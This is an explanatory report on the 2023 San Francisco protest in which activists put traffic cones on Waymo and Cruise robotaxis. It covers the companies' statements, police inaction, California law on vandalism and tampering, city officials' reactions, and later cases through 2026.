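# How Waymo, Cruise, the police and San Francisco officials responded to the coning of robotaxis in 2023

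## What was coning, and why did it start in July 2023?

Coning was a street protest against robotaxis, cars that carry passengers without a human driver. In San Francisco in the summer of 2023, activists placed traffic cones on the hoods of empty robotaxis, which immobilized each car until someone removed the cone or reset the car. A group called Safe Street Rebel launched the campaign in early July under the name Week of Cone. About a week later, a state commission was due to vote on Waymo and Cruise, the two companies that ran most of the city's robotaxis. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Waymo, and General Motors owned most of Cruise.

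By July 2023, Waymo and Cruise were already running robotaxis in San Francisco, at first with a human safety driver on board and later, in many of the cars, with nobody inside. In August 2023 Waymo had a permit for 250 cars and kept about 100 on the road at a time, while Cruise ran 100 by day and 300 at night, according to the NPR report *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (KQED, 2023). *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) cites Bloomberg figures from that June showing a waiting list of more than 80,000 people for Waymo and about 1,000 Cruise trips a day.

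### The group and its grievance

Safe Street Rebel had been staging street protests for two years before it began putting cones on robotaxis. It first drew attention in 2021, during a dispute over a city plan to let cars onto the Great Highway. The following year, its members blocked in vehicles parked in the bike lanes on Valencia Street, using signs that copied the "just a minute" notes some drivers leave on their windshields. They also put up about two dozen signs at bus stops they considered too easy to miss, many of which the transit agency removed. This history comes from Mission Local (2023), a local news site whose reporter followed four members on the night of 8 July. Strong Towns' *Autonomous Taxis Are Causing (Dangerous) Headaches for San Franciscans* (2023) describes the group as decentralised and largely anonymous, with "the end of car dominance" among its aims.

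So the group objected to cars in general, and robotaxis were the newest kind. Both companies said that their cars were far safer than human drivers, and several cyclists commenting on Mission Local's article agreed that they would rather share the road with a robotaxi than with someone drunk or distracted. That comparison does little to persuade someone who wants fewer cars, because the alternative they have in mind is a bus or a bicycle. The activists disputed the safety claim, but they also had a complaint that would apply even if the cars drove perfectly. They told the television station KPIX, whose report appeared as KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), that robotaxis were drawing resources away from public transport.

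Mission Local found that a good number of the protesters worked in the tech industry. One participant said this explained the protest, because people who work with code tend to trust computers less. Another said that a society can choose which technologies it wants.

The group's members wore masks, and the man who spoke to KPIX went by "John". The group would talk to NPR only on condition of anonymity because it was unclear whether coning was legal.

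### Why they started when they did

On 5 July 2023 Safe Street Rebel posted a video announcing the Week of Cone. The group said it chose the timing because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state body that decides whether robotaxi companies may carry paying passengers, was going to vote on 13 July on expanding the service. The companies promised less traffic and fewer collisions. The activists replied that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and amounted to "a surveillance nightmare". They urged residents to join the coning and take part in the commission's meeting. "John" later said the aim was to get more people to consider whether they wanted robotaxis on their roads, and to get regulators to listen to the people the cars affected.

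The four members whom Mission Local followed were also irritated by the self-driving cars on the Wiggle, a flat, zig-zagging route that lets cyclists cross the Haight without climbing hills. They spent much of their evening there and counted about eight of the cars in 45 minutes. One member asked why the cars could not take any of the other roads. The members recalled that on an earlier night five Cruise cars had passed in a row, all apparently on the same route.

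An organiser told NPR that the group chose a cone because they thought it made "a funny image that could captivate people", with a machine backed by billions of dollars disabled by an object found at any roadworks. Within four days, one of the group's posts had roughly 4.6 million views, and about 35 media outlets had asked for interviews. The original video disappeared from TikTok, which did not answer Taylor's questions about the removal, but copies kept circulating elsewhere.

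San Francisco had seen similar protests before. Activists had blockaded the private buses that carry Google's employees to work, and people had thrown some rental scooters into the Bay after companies filled the sidewalks with them. Manissa Maharawal, an American University professor who has studied these protests, told NPR that companies try out their products in the city with very little input from residents. The same complaint was behind coning. "John" said San Franciscans were tired of being "tech's guinea pigs".

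### What the cone did

An NPR reporter watched two masked people run up to a driverless car and put a cone on its hood. The car's side lights began to flash orange, and it stayed where it was.

News reports differ slightly on how a coned car could be freed. NPR reported that it stayed frozen until someone removed the cone, which any passer-by could do, while KPIX reported that a company technician had to come and reset it. In practice the companies sent crews, and the activists told Mission Local that a crew could reach a car within ten minutes.

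The reason coning worked is less certain than most retellings suggest. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency and stop. Waymo responded that this understanding of how its cars operate was incorrect, but did not give a correct explanation in that statement. Neither Waymo nor Cruise answered when NPR asked why a cone could disable their cars. The closest thing to an independent explanation came from Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Irvine. Wan had found that ordinary objects on or near the road can make self-driving software stop abruptly or swerve, partly because its designers make it as cautious as possible, treating a safety violation as much more serious than an unnecessary stop. This fits what people saw, but Wan worked with open-source data rather than Waymo's or Cruise's own systems, so it remains a plausible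 guess about these cars.

The companies probably lost little driving time. The group stopped about ten vehicles on its most productive night of the first week, and it sometimes stopped the same Cruise car more than once, which it could tell because each car has its own name. If a crew freed every car in ten minutes, ten stops would take less than two hours of driving in total from fleets that together had up to 400 cars on the road at night. The ten-minute figure comes from the activists and is a fast time, so the real loss may have been several times larger, but it would still have been small. Later totals were vague. KPIX reported dozens of cars after about two weeks, and NPR was still reporting dozens in late August.

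Coning also affected other drivers, because the stopped cars took up road. On 8 July the group coned a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street, and the two cars obstructed the street until the crews came.

### The rules, and one failure

The group had rules to limit this sort of trouble. Members coned only empty cars and avoided bus stops and cars in the middle of an intersection, to keep the protest, as they saw it, "provocative" rather than disruptive. In a recording Kerr narrated for NPR, one member can be heard warning another off a crosswalk. Members also said they never took a cone that was marking a real hazard. One reader asked how they could know, since workers often put out cones because a hazard is hard to see.

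The rule to cone only empty cars mattered most, because coning a car with someone inside would be an act against a person rather than a prank on a company. The rule failed on the night of 8 July, in front of a journalist, when the group tried to cone a Waymo whose windows were too dark to see through. A woman inside swore at them and shouted that she was in there. Afterwards the members agreed to say "clear" once they were sure a car had no passengers.

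The group appears to have meant its rule, since it admitted the mistake and changed its practice the same night. But members were checking for passengers through tinted glass, in the dark and in a hurry, so the rule would sometimes fail. KPIX's later report that the group "only disables empty cars" describes what the group intended more accurately than what it did. It is hard to say how often the rule failed on nights when no reporter was there.

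### Who had power over robotaxis

Two California agencies, rather than the city of San Francisco, decide whether robotaxis may use the city's streets. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may put driverless cars on public roads. To carry the public in them, the company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which it can keep only while its DMV permit is in good standing. The city could petition these agencies but could not overrule them. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says that the two agencies have overlapping jurisdiction and that the city had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before any expansion. One of the activists told Mission Local that the decision lay with a state-wide committee and not with the Board of Supervisors, the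 city's legislature.

News reports often described the vote as a decision on whether robotaxis could operate across San Francisco around the clock. That was not quite the question. The California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023) sets out what each company could already do in the city:

| Service in San Francisco before the vote | Cruise | Waymo |
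|---|---|---|
| Free rides, no safety driver | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour |
| Paid rides, safety driver on board | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour |
| Paid rides, no safety driver | Limited areas, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Not permitted |

The vote affected only the bottom row of the table. If the companies had lost, their driverless cars would still have been on the streets at every hour, carrying passengers for free. But a company can hardly build a taxi business on free rides, so the activists were right to see the vote as one about growth, even though it could not have removed robotaxis from the streets, as some of them wanted.

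The commission postponed its vote from 13 July to 10 August, when it approved both requests by 3 to 1. In announcing the result, it gave no reason for the delay and did not mention the protest, so there is little evidence that the coning caused the postponement. Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare robotaxis with human drivers, but said he believed the technology could make roads safer. San Francisco then filed motions asking the commission to suspend its approvals, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

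Within days, the other state agency, the DMV, made Cruise cut its fleet by half after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck in mid-August. Safe Street Rebel's campaign was named for a single week, but its members were still going out at night with cones in late August.

The DMV still uses this power. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways after the company's cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

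### What became of the two companies

Cruise kept its new permission for less than eleven weeks. The California DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED (2023) traced the decision to a collision on 2 October that seriously injured a pedestrian, and reported that Cruise had failed to disclose the full details. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work.

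Waymo, by contrast, expanded. By October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), and operated in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). That September, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cited a Bloomberg estimate that more than 1,200 of those cars were in the San Francisco area, compared with the 250 for which Waymo had a permit in the summer of 2023.

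## What did Waymo and Cruise say and do about it?

Waymo and Cruise each responded to the Week of Cone with a short statement, and each company gave its own statement to multiple news outlets in nearly the same wording. Gizmodo's *San Francisco Protesters Are Decorating Self-Driving Cars With Traffic Cones* quotes both statements in full.

Waymo said that the activists misunderstood how its cars work, and that coning "is vandalism" and "encourages unsafe and disrespectful behavior on our roadways". It also said it would notify law enforcement of any "unwanted or unsafe interference" with its cars.

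Cruise defended its service without accusing anyone of a crime. Its spokesperson, Hannah Lindow, said the company gave free rides to late-night service workers who had no reliable alternative, had delivered over two million meals to San Franciscans short of food, and collected surplus food from local businesses. She said obstructing the cars gets in the way of this work and "risks creating traffic congestion for local residents".

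At least one outlet confused the two companies. CarExpert's *Activists' simple solution to stopping autonomous vehicles* attributes the "vandalism" quotation to Cruise, citing the technology site TechCrunch. The error makes it look as if Cruise had accused the activists of a crime and threatened them with the police. TechCrunch appears to have correctly attributed the quotation to Waymo, judging by the long extract in Slashdot's *Robotaxi Haters In San Francisco Are Disabling the AVs With Traffic Cones*, where Cruise's own statement follows it. Waymo also gave the quotation directly to the car site The Drive for *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, and Mission Local and KSL TV attribute the word to Waymo too.

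Waymo's first claim is hard to assess because the company did not say what the activists had got wrong. News outlets also disagreed about why the cars stopped. Mission Local thought the cars treated a cone as a sign of an emergency, while Axios' *Robotaxis face their moment of truth* (2023) says the cones blocked the sensors. Waymo may well have been right that the popular explanation was wrong, but the cones did stop the cars.

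### The meals and the free rides

Cruise did do the community work it described, but it had delivered most of the meals well before anyone coned a car. Its page for Giving Tuesday in 2022 already put the total at 2.3 million, more than the two million that Lindow cited. The deliveries began early in the pandemic, when the San Francisco-Marin Food Bank and a nonprofit called SF New Deal needed more vehicles. Cruise had also pledged 1% of its fleet to community work, which would be three cars out of 300. In an interview for the San Francisco-Marin Food Bank's *Technology That Makes an Impact*, Cruise explained that it later added free rides for late-shift workers, again with SF New Deal.

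Lindow had a point that the activists' rule of coning only empty cars did not address. The rule protected passengers inside a car but not people waiting for one, since a robotaxi has no passengers when it is on its way to pick up a night worker or deliver food. A cone could have left a cleaner without a ride home at two in the morning, though Lindow gave no such example in her statement.

Cruise's spokesperson also weakened the company's argument by telling Taylor, in the same reply that listed the meals and rides, that the cones had little impact on the fleet. If so, the cones can't have disrupted the meals and rides much either.

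### Did coned cars endanger anyone or block traffic?

The coned cars certainly blocked traffic, so Cruise's warning about congestion looks fair, at least for the street where a car was standing. Kari Paul, a Guardian reporter, spent a night out with the group and saw a driver stuck behind a coned car, honking. Five Cruise cars also piled up that night. On 8 July, the group left two cars in the middle of Steiner Street. CarExpert pointed out the irony that the activists' complaints included cars stopping in the middle of the road.

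Some of this was deliberate. In a post that The Drive quoted, the group promised that anyone who put a cone on an empty robotaxi would create "temporary traffic calming", a planners' term for speed humps and other measures that slow cars. On 23 July the group joked that "Comrade Cruise" had trapped drivers by stalling two cars at opposite ends of a block. In that post, which KSL TV reproduced, the group did not say whether cones were involved. The joke still suggests that the group was not very worried about holding up drivers, even if it avoided bus stops and intersections.

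No known report describes a crash, an injury or a late ambulance caused by a coned car. This is some evidence in the activists' favour, but it is weaker than it sounds because there were not many conings. Suppose there were 50, which fits the "dozens" in the news reports. If something has not happened in *n* tries, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate at about 3/*n*. For 50 conings that is 6%. So even if reporters would have heard about every accident, the rate of serious trouble could still have been as high as one in 17 conings. The true risk was probably far lower, but the absence of reported accidents is not enough to show that.

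There are also reasons to expect some risk from coning. According to Taylor, San Francisco's fire chief had counted 66 incidents involving robotaxis since May 2022, including some in which cars blocked fire engines. Cones can explain few or none of these, because the count dates from the very start of the campaign. But a stopped robotaxi can block a fire engine whether its software failed or somebody put a cone on its hood. People who cone a car can choose a quieter place to stop it, and the group's rules were meant to make them do so. The city's transport agency was also worried about blocked streets, whatever the cause.

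Electrek's *How an orange cone has become the symbol of opposition* (2023) raises a second danger, that someone might take a cone from a construction zone that needed it. The group's members said they never did this. But their video told viewers that cones were "everywhere" and that anyone could join in, and the people who did had not spent several nights working out rules with the group. The video did tell them to be gentle and to check that the car was empty. These imitators make Waymo's third claim, that coning *encourages* unsafe behaviour, plausible, since running into the road at night to stop a car is hard to call safe. The number of imitators is unclear. TechCrunch reported that some people seemed to be sending in their own pictures, but could not say how many.

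### How much driving time did the companies lose?

Neither company published figures on the disruption, but a rough estimate from the numbers already reported suggests it was very small, which supports what Cruise told Taylor. The group stopped ten cars on its busiest night, a quick rescue took ten minutes, and Cruise had 300 cars on the road and Waymo had 100.

If a night is eight hours long, like the 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. period in which Cruise could then charge for driverless rides, the two fleets together would drive 400 × 8 = 3,200 car-hours. Ten cars stopped for ten minutes each would lose 100 minutes, or about 1.7 car-hours, which is 0.05% of the total. If every rescue took an hour, the loss would be 10 car-hours, or 0.3%.

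Cruise was speaking only about its own fleet, and the ten cars may not have been evenly split, so it is worth seeing what happens if they all belonged to one company:

| Whose cars the group stopped | Car-hours in the night | Loss at 10 minutes each | Loss at 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies' | 3,200 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Only Cruise's | 2,400 | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Only Waymo's | 800 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

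This calculation leaves out the crews' wages, riders who gave up waiting, and cars that other people coned. It also leaves out robotaxis held up by a stopped car, which the pile-up that Paul saw suggests can happen. But even if each of the ten conings had tied up five cars for a full hour, the two fleets would have lost 50 car-hours, or 1.6% of their night. The calculation also uses the group's best night. On 8 July, with a reporter watching, the group stopped three cars. At ten minutes a car, activists would have had to cone 192 cars for the two companies to lose 1% of a night's car-hours.

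Cruise's claim of little impact holds up if "impact" means driving time, but not necessarily if it means publicity, which is what the activists wanted.

Cruise said both that the cones hardly mattered and that they risked congestion. These claims are compatible, because nearly all of the fleet's 400 cars drove on as usual, while each coned car could still block the drivers behind it. If six drivers each wait ten minutes behind a coned robotaxi, they lose an hour between them, while the company loses ten minutes of one car's time. This is awkward for the activists, because wherever a coned car held up several people, the protest took more time from the public than from the company it was aimed at.

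### What the companies did on the street

Waymo and Cruise mostly sent people to free the cars. Gizmodo reported that the city's transport agency told the TV station KRON4 that a maintenance worker had to reset a car each time. This matches KPIX's account but not NPR's.

The activists said the companies also changed their cars' routes. This is hard to confirm, because the companies did not publish their routing and people watching from the kerb can't easily tell a response to cones from an ordinary change in demand or software. A change would have made sense, since the group waited on the routes the cars used most, and "John", its unofficial spokesperson, had described this method on television. It would also have given the activists a little of what they wanted, if it meant fewer robotaxis on the Wiggle.

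A more serious allegation was that Cruise employees had harassed activists. Cruise denied it. The two sides could have confronted each other, because the crews came quickly and the activists sometimes stayed to photograph the stopped cars. However, neither side's account has been confirmed.

Both companies declined to say how many of their cars people had coned, according to Carlist's *Grassroots Movement Rebels Against Robotaxis In San Francisco* (2023). The activists were therefore the main source of figures on the protest. The companies presumably knew the number, since they sent the crews, but they may not have wanted to give the activists a number to beat or publicize how easily the cars could be stopped.

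### Cruise's advertisement

On 13 July 2023, eight days after Safe Street Rebel announced the Week of Cone, Cruise ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times and several California newspapers under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". The advertisement was more likely part of Cruise's campaign for its permit than a reply to the cones, although Axios covered both in the same article. The state commission had been due to vote that day and had postponed the decision only earlier that week. In a post that SFist (2023) reproduced, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that it was time to "fully embrace AVs". Drew Pusateri, a Cruise spokesman, told Axios that "local leaders and regulators" should look for ways to make roads safer instead of blocking the technology. Waymo made the same case, saying that every day of delay had "critical impacts on road safety".

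Cruise's advertisement cited the 42,795 people killed in American car crashes the year before. Joan Claybrook, who ran the federal road safety agency in the late 1970s, called it "unscrupulous" to use those deaths to promote a product she considered unproven and unsafe (Dnistran, 2023, *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism*).

The death toll of 42,795 is a good reason to want safer cars, but Cruise and Waymo had not yet driven far enough to show that theirs would reduce it. They told NPR in August that they had driven "millions" of driverless miles without killing anyone (KQED carried the report). Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so that toll comes to about one death for every 75 million miles, and human drivers would usually also cover the companies' distance without a death.

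Cruise had better evidence on collisions, which are much more common. By the company's own count, over its first million driverless miles its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Even if accurate, these figures do not measure the blocked streets that people complained about, because a robotaxi that sits in front of a fire engine without touching it is not counted as a collision. SFist noticed that city officials talked about incidents, which included blocked traffic and obstructed fire crews, while the companies preferred to talk about crashes.

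### After the August vote

After the commission approved both permits on 10 August, Cruise treated the protest as more or less over. According to Carlist, Lindow said that coning had fallen sharply since the vote and had been "tied to that moment". She still objected to the remaining coning, and in late August she repeated the warning about congestion almost word for word, according to Creative Collaboration's *Protesters continue coning GM’s Cruise, Waymo vehicles* (2023).

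The activists disagreed, and the day after the vote Safe Street Rebel promised "more cones" in a post that Fortune (2023) reproduced. A 27-year-old spokesman who gave his name as Andy said it was "definitely not over". NPR found members still going out at night later that month.

Both sides could be right, since activists could have kept coning cars but done it less often. A fall would be unsurprising after the vote that had given the campaign its deadline. But Cruise released no counts from before or after 10 August, so nobody outside the company could check how sharp the fall was. Part of it may also have been because the DMV made Cruise halve its fleet in the second half of August, which left activists with half as many Cruise cars to cone.

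## Was coning a crime, and did the police act?

Coning was probably illegal in California, though probably not as vandalism. No court appears to have ruled on its legality, so any answer depends on the wording of the statutes. No report describes the police arresting or citing a member of Safe Street Rebel for coning.

The San Francisco Police Department (SFPD) said very little about coning. In July 2023 Mission Local asked it whether coning was a crime and had received no reply by the time the article came out. In August, according to Carlist, police spokesperson Kathryn Winters said she had no information about any arrests or "any police action" over coning. Carlist's account appears to be second-hand, rewritten from another outlet's story. Creative Collaboration reposted part of that story, but without the police statement. Winters's statement doesn't rule out police action, but she would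 probably have heard about an arrest, since the campaign had been in the news since early July.

Despite their jokes, the activists admitted to Mission Local that the cones were legally "more edgy" than their earlier protests.

### The vandalism argument

Waymo had called coning vandalism, but Andy, Safe Street Rebel's spokesman, preferred the word "shenanigans". According to Carlist, the group said that California's criminal code defines vandalism as "maliciously damaging, destroying, or defacing" property, and that its actions did not meet that definition.

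Under section 594 of the Penal Code, a prosecutor has to prove that the property belonged to someone else, that the accused acted maliciously, and that the accused damaged it, destroyed it, or defaced it with graffiti or other inscribed material. Nobody disputes who owned the cars. Malice is easier to prove than it sounds, because the Penal Code defines it to include a wish to vex or annoy another person, and people coned the cars partly to annoy the companies. The remaining question is whether the cone damaged, destroyed or defaced the car.

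A cone set gently on the hood normally doesn't deface or destroy the car, which works perfectly once a technician lifts the cone off. A prosecutor could argue that a car is "damaged" for as long as it can't drive, but that seems a stretch, because the statute is about harm to the car itself and the company has lost only some use of the car.

The activists' defence therefore looks right for an ordinary coning. It would fail if a cone scratched the paint or cracked a sensor, however cheap the repair, because Section 594 sets no minimum amount of damage. The section's $400 threshold only determines whether prosecutors may charge the vandalism as a felony.

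### Tampering and interference

That defence answers the charge of vandalism, which is a long way from showing that coning was lawful. A reader who commented on Mission Local's article listed three sections of the California Vehicle Code that might apply:

| Vehicle Code section | What it forbids | Fit with a cone on an empty robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| 10852 (tampering) | Wilfully injuring or tampering with a vehicle, or breaking or removing part of it, without the owner's consent | Good, if "tampering" covers an object that only rests on the car |
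| 10853 (malicious mischief) | Climbing into or onto a vehicle intending mischief or another crime; trying to work the controls or another mechanism of an unattended vehicle at rest; setting such a vehicle in motion | Poor |
| 21701 (interference) | Wilfully interfering with the driver, or with the vehicle's mechanism, so as to affect the driver's control | Good, if an empty robotaxi has a "driver" |

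Tampering is the most promising of the three for a prosecutor. The activists acted on purpose and without the companies' consent. The section does not require damage, since it lists injuring a vehicle and tampering with it as alternatives. It is less clear that coning counts as tampering, because the Vehicle Code does not define "tamper". In ordinary English the word means meddling with something to interfere with how it works, and the activists used the cones solely to stop the cars from working.

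Coning a robotaxi might be closest to sticking tape over a car's reversing camera, which many people would call tampering even though it leaves no damage. A defence lawyer would say that tampering suggests altering a part, such as loosening a wheel nut, and that nobody would call it tampering to put a cone on the hood of an ordinary parked car. But a cone does nothing to an ordinary car's systems. The offence is a misdemeanour, so a conviction would have meant a criminal record rather than a traffic ticket.

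Section 10853 is hard to apply to coning because the activists did not climb onto the cars or touch their controls. A prosecutor would have to argue that blocking a sensor amounts to manipulating a "device", and show that the car was at rest and unattended. But the group often coned cars mid-trip, and a defendant could argue that a car is not unattended if its owner monitors it remotely.

Section 21701 is hard to apply to an empty robotaxi because it refers to a "driver". The Vehicle Code defines a driver as a person who drives a vehicle or has actual physical control of it, and no such person is on board. Under section 38750, California's statute on autonomous vehicles, the "operator" of a car with nobody in the driver's seat is whoever causes the technology to engage, which could mean someone at Waymo or Cruise. But section 21701 uses the word "driver", and courts generally resolve real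 doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

The same gap has worked to the companies' advantage. L.A. Taco complained in *What Happens When a Waymo Gets Pulled Over in Los Angeles?* (2025) that self-driving cars were effectively immune to traffic rules until the law caught up. It would be awkward for a company to avoid a ticket by saying its car had no driver, then claim the car had one when somebody put a cone on the hood.

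The reader also warned that coning in a group "adds a conspiracy charge". In California, people commit conspiracy if they agree to commit a crime and one of them takes a step towards it. The charge needs an underlying crime, so it would raise the same doubt about what "tamper" means.

### Blocked streets and PG&E's cones

Some conings may have broken section 647c of the Penal Code, which makes it a misdemeanour to wilfully and maliciously obstruct the free movement of any person on a street. The law could apply to the obstruction of drivers stuck behind an empty robotaxi, though not of the robotaxi itself. The activists could argue that they were targeting the robotaxi and that the delay to everyone else was a side effect, but their own posts about "temporary traffic calming" and trapped drivers would make this harder to believe. Where other cars could easily get past, there would be little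 obstruction to prosecute, so legality could vary even between conings on the same night.

The cones had owners too. Those the group used on 8 July were marked "PG&E", the initials of the local gas and electricity company, and Mission Local wrote that they had "migrated" from the Sunset District. One member claimed that city departments all steal each other's cones. Another said that cones, like umbrellas, don't really belong to anyone.

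This joke is a weak legal defence. Theft usually requires an intention to keep the property from its owner for good, or for long enough to deprive the owner of most of its value. But California also treats a finder as a thief if the finder keeps lost property despite a clue to its owner and makes no reasonable effort to return it. A company's name on a cone would probably count as one. In the group's favour, members said they took only unused, abandoned cones and left their last spare at the end of the night near a dumpster where other cones already stood, which looks more like borrowing without permission. Taking a cone that was marking a hazard would be more serious, because section 21464 of the Vehicle Code separately bans removing official traffic-control devices, but the group said it never did this.

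### What happened when people damaged the cars

The police acted quickly when the damage was clear. On 26 June 2024 a robotaxi company reported that someone had slashed the tyres of 20 of its cars over three days. The SFPD (2024) said officers found the suspect's vehicle the same day, and announced an arrest. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) charged the suspect with 17 counts of vandalism, each for more than $400 of damage, and said that cameras in the Waymo cars had recorded every incident. The defendant pleaded not guilty.

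Waymo also sued that defendant and one other person in 2024 over damaged cars. The Independent, reporting on the lawsuits, listed coning among the earlier attacks on the company's fleet, but no report describes Waymo suing anyone over a cone alone. Waymo might have had a claim for trespass to chattels, which in Californian civil law means interfering with someone else's belongings. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about unwanted emails, the state's Supreme Court held that the interference must damage the property or impair how it functions, and a cone does impair a robotaxi. But the damages for ten minutes of one car's time would hardly have covered the filing fee, and Waymo would first have had to find out whom to sue.

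The closest thing to a coning prosecution in San Francisco came in August 2025, two years after the Week of Cone. Prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man with three counts of vandalism over $400 and one count under $400 with prior vandalism convictions, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). The complaint describes four attacks, according to Particle.news' *San Francisco Charges Man in SoMa Waymo Vandalism Spree*. He allegedly placed a cone on a Waymo's sensors on 4 July, and in other attacks allegedly damaged tyres, a mirror and a sensor, and stomped on a windshield.

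The four counts seem to correspond to the four attacks. If so, prosecutors treated putting a cone on the sensors as vandalism, perhaps as the count for damage under $400. This is weak evidence against the activists' defence, because Particle.news is an aggregator and it is unclear from its summary whether the cone broke anything. Prosecutors also had a strong reason to add a fourth incident to the three expensive ones, since they were asking a judge to keep the man in custody and alleged that he had committed some of the offences while on release in other felony cases. A charge is also only an accusation, and we can infer little from it about how a court would treat someone who only put a cone on a hood.

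### Why the police may have held back

The SFPD gave no public reason for its inaction, so the explanations here are inferences.

The activists were hard to catch. They wore masks, and in the coning that KQED described, they left on e-bikes as soon as the cone was on the hood. Even when they stayed longer, an officer would have needed to be nearby to catch them.

California's rules on arrest probably mattered more than the masks. An officer can generally arrest someone for a misdemeanour without a warrant only if the offence happens in the officer's presence. The rule does not apply to felonies, and prosecutors can charge vandalism as a felony once the damage reaches $400. Slashing a robotaxi's tyres can easily do that much damage, but putting a cone on its hood is at most a misdemeanour, unless prosecutors stretch to a conspiracy charge. To pursue a coning that no officer saw, the police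 would have had to identify a masked cyclist from the car's video and then ask a judge for a warrant. A busy department might understandably not do this over an act that left no damage, under a statute that does not define its key word.

The companies' behaviour may also have played a part. Waymo had promised to notify law enforcement, but no report says how often it did so or whether it pressed for charges. With a state vote coming up, it may not have wanted a trial that gave the activists more publicity. The police had their own complaints about robotaxis, but there is no evidence that these affected how they treated the people who coned the cars.

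### Denver in November 2026

Three years later, prosecutors in Denver faced a similar question in a case where the police had much more evidence. A man with a ponytail had been stopping Waymo's robotaxis by pulling up in front of them in a Toyota Corolla, then hemming them in with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. A Waymo investigator told police that the company had recorded the incidents. There were 30, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… God's work*, including seven in October. All of this comes from the Denver Post, which obtained a police report and conducted interviews. Other outlets then summarised its reporting.

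The Denver district attorney's office at first told the Denver Post, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Its spokesman, Matt Jablow, is quoted in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). He was less definite in a second statement, to Denverite, saying that the office was collecting evidence of "potential damage" and would work with the City Attorney to find "the most appropriate legal mechanism to make this behavior stop". *Denver's Mystery Egg Bandit Keeps Trapping Waymo Cars and Throwing Eggs* (94.5 The Buzz, 2026) says the office called the incidents a civil matter, but it comes from a Houston radio show's blog, and neither statement quoted by Tangermann uses that phrase.

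Waymo called the eggings vandalism, as it had called coning in 2023. Its spokesperson, Dan Mahoney, said vandalism "of any kind is unacceptable" and that the company would support officers who saw conduct they thought warranted enforcement. Waymo also said the eggings had cost it money, but reports differ on how much. Tangermann puts the total at roughly $2,000. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, says Waymo had to take the cars out of service and pay "up to $2,000" to clean them, which could mean per car.

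The $2,000 figure is much more plausible as a total than as a cost per car. Spread over 30 incidents, it comes to about $67 each, or $286 each if it covers only the seven in October. Either is a believable price for washing egg off a car. At $2,000 a car, the 30 incidents would have cost $60,000.

The difference could matter in court. Colorado's nearest equivalent to vandalism is criminal mischief, which means knowingly damaging someone else's property. The state grades the offence by the cost of the damage in a single episode, and it becomes a felony at $2,000. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that a senior prosecutor in El Paso County received a felony summons for criminal mischief after allegedly throwing a glass container at a passing car and shattering its rear windshield. The damage came to more than $2,000. An egging that costs $67 to wash off would be a petty offence at most, and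 only if a court accepted that cleaning costs count as damage.

Jablow's first statement seems to cover only criminal mischief. Colorado also has offences of tampering with property and obstructing a street, which don't require damage, and boxing in a car with cones and a Corolla looks closer to those. The decision to involve the City Attorney makes sense because that office prosecutes breaches of Denver's own ordinances, which may suit the behaviour better than a state charge of criminal mischief.

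Nobody had charged the man in Denver as of 3 December 2026, when Stumpf's article appeared. The police had photographs and video of him, and had traced the Corolla's registration to a company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers. Masks and fast bicycles could on their own have explained the lack of arrests in San Francisco, but they can't explain the lack of charges in Denver, where prosecutors said they were unsure whether the man had committed a crime. That makes it a little more likely that uncertainty about the law also held back the police in San Francisco, although California's statutes are different and nobody there threw eggs.

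## How did city officials and the press react?

San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, did not support coning, although it agreed with much of what the activists said about robotaxis. In a July 2023 tweet that Mission Local quoted, the agency said it "does not endorse ANY actions that may increase the number of disabled AVs" on the city's streets. It then repeated its complaint that disabled autonomous vehicles got in the way of emergency crews, public transport and other travelers.

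These two positions are consistent because the SFMTA objected to robotaxis stopping in the road, and coning makes another one stop. City officials also warned that the protest could worsen congestion, according to TechSpot (2023), citing the TV station KRON4. The tweet was still fairly mild, since it didn't call coning illegal or ask anyone to stop.

The SFMTA may also have been protecting its position with the companies and the state. Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran the agency until the end of 2024, told Zipper in an interview in *What Robotaxis Brought San Francisco* that he had tried to support the industry as "a partner with prudence". He recalled telling Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, that he couldn't have dozens of stopped Cruise cars blocking his train lines. By Tumlin's account, Vogt pounded the table and called him the "single greatest threat" to the American industry. An agency with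 that reputation had good reason not to endorse disabling the cars.

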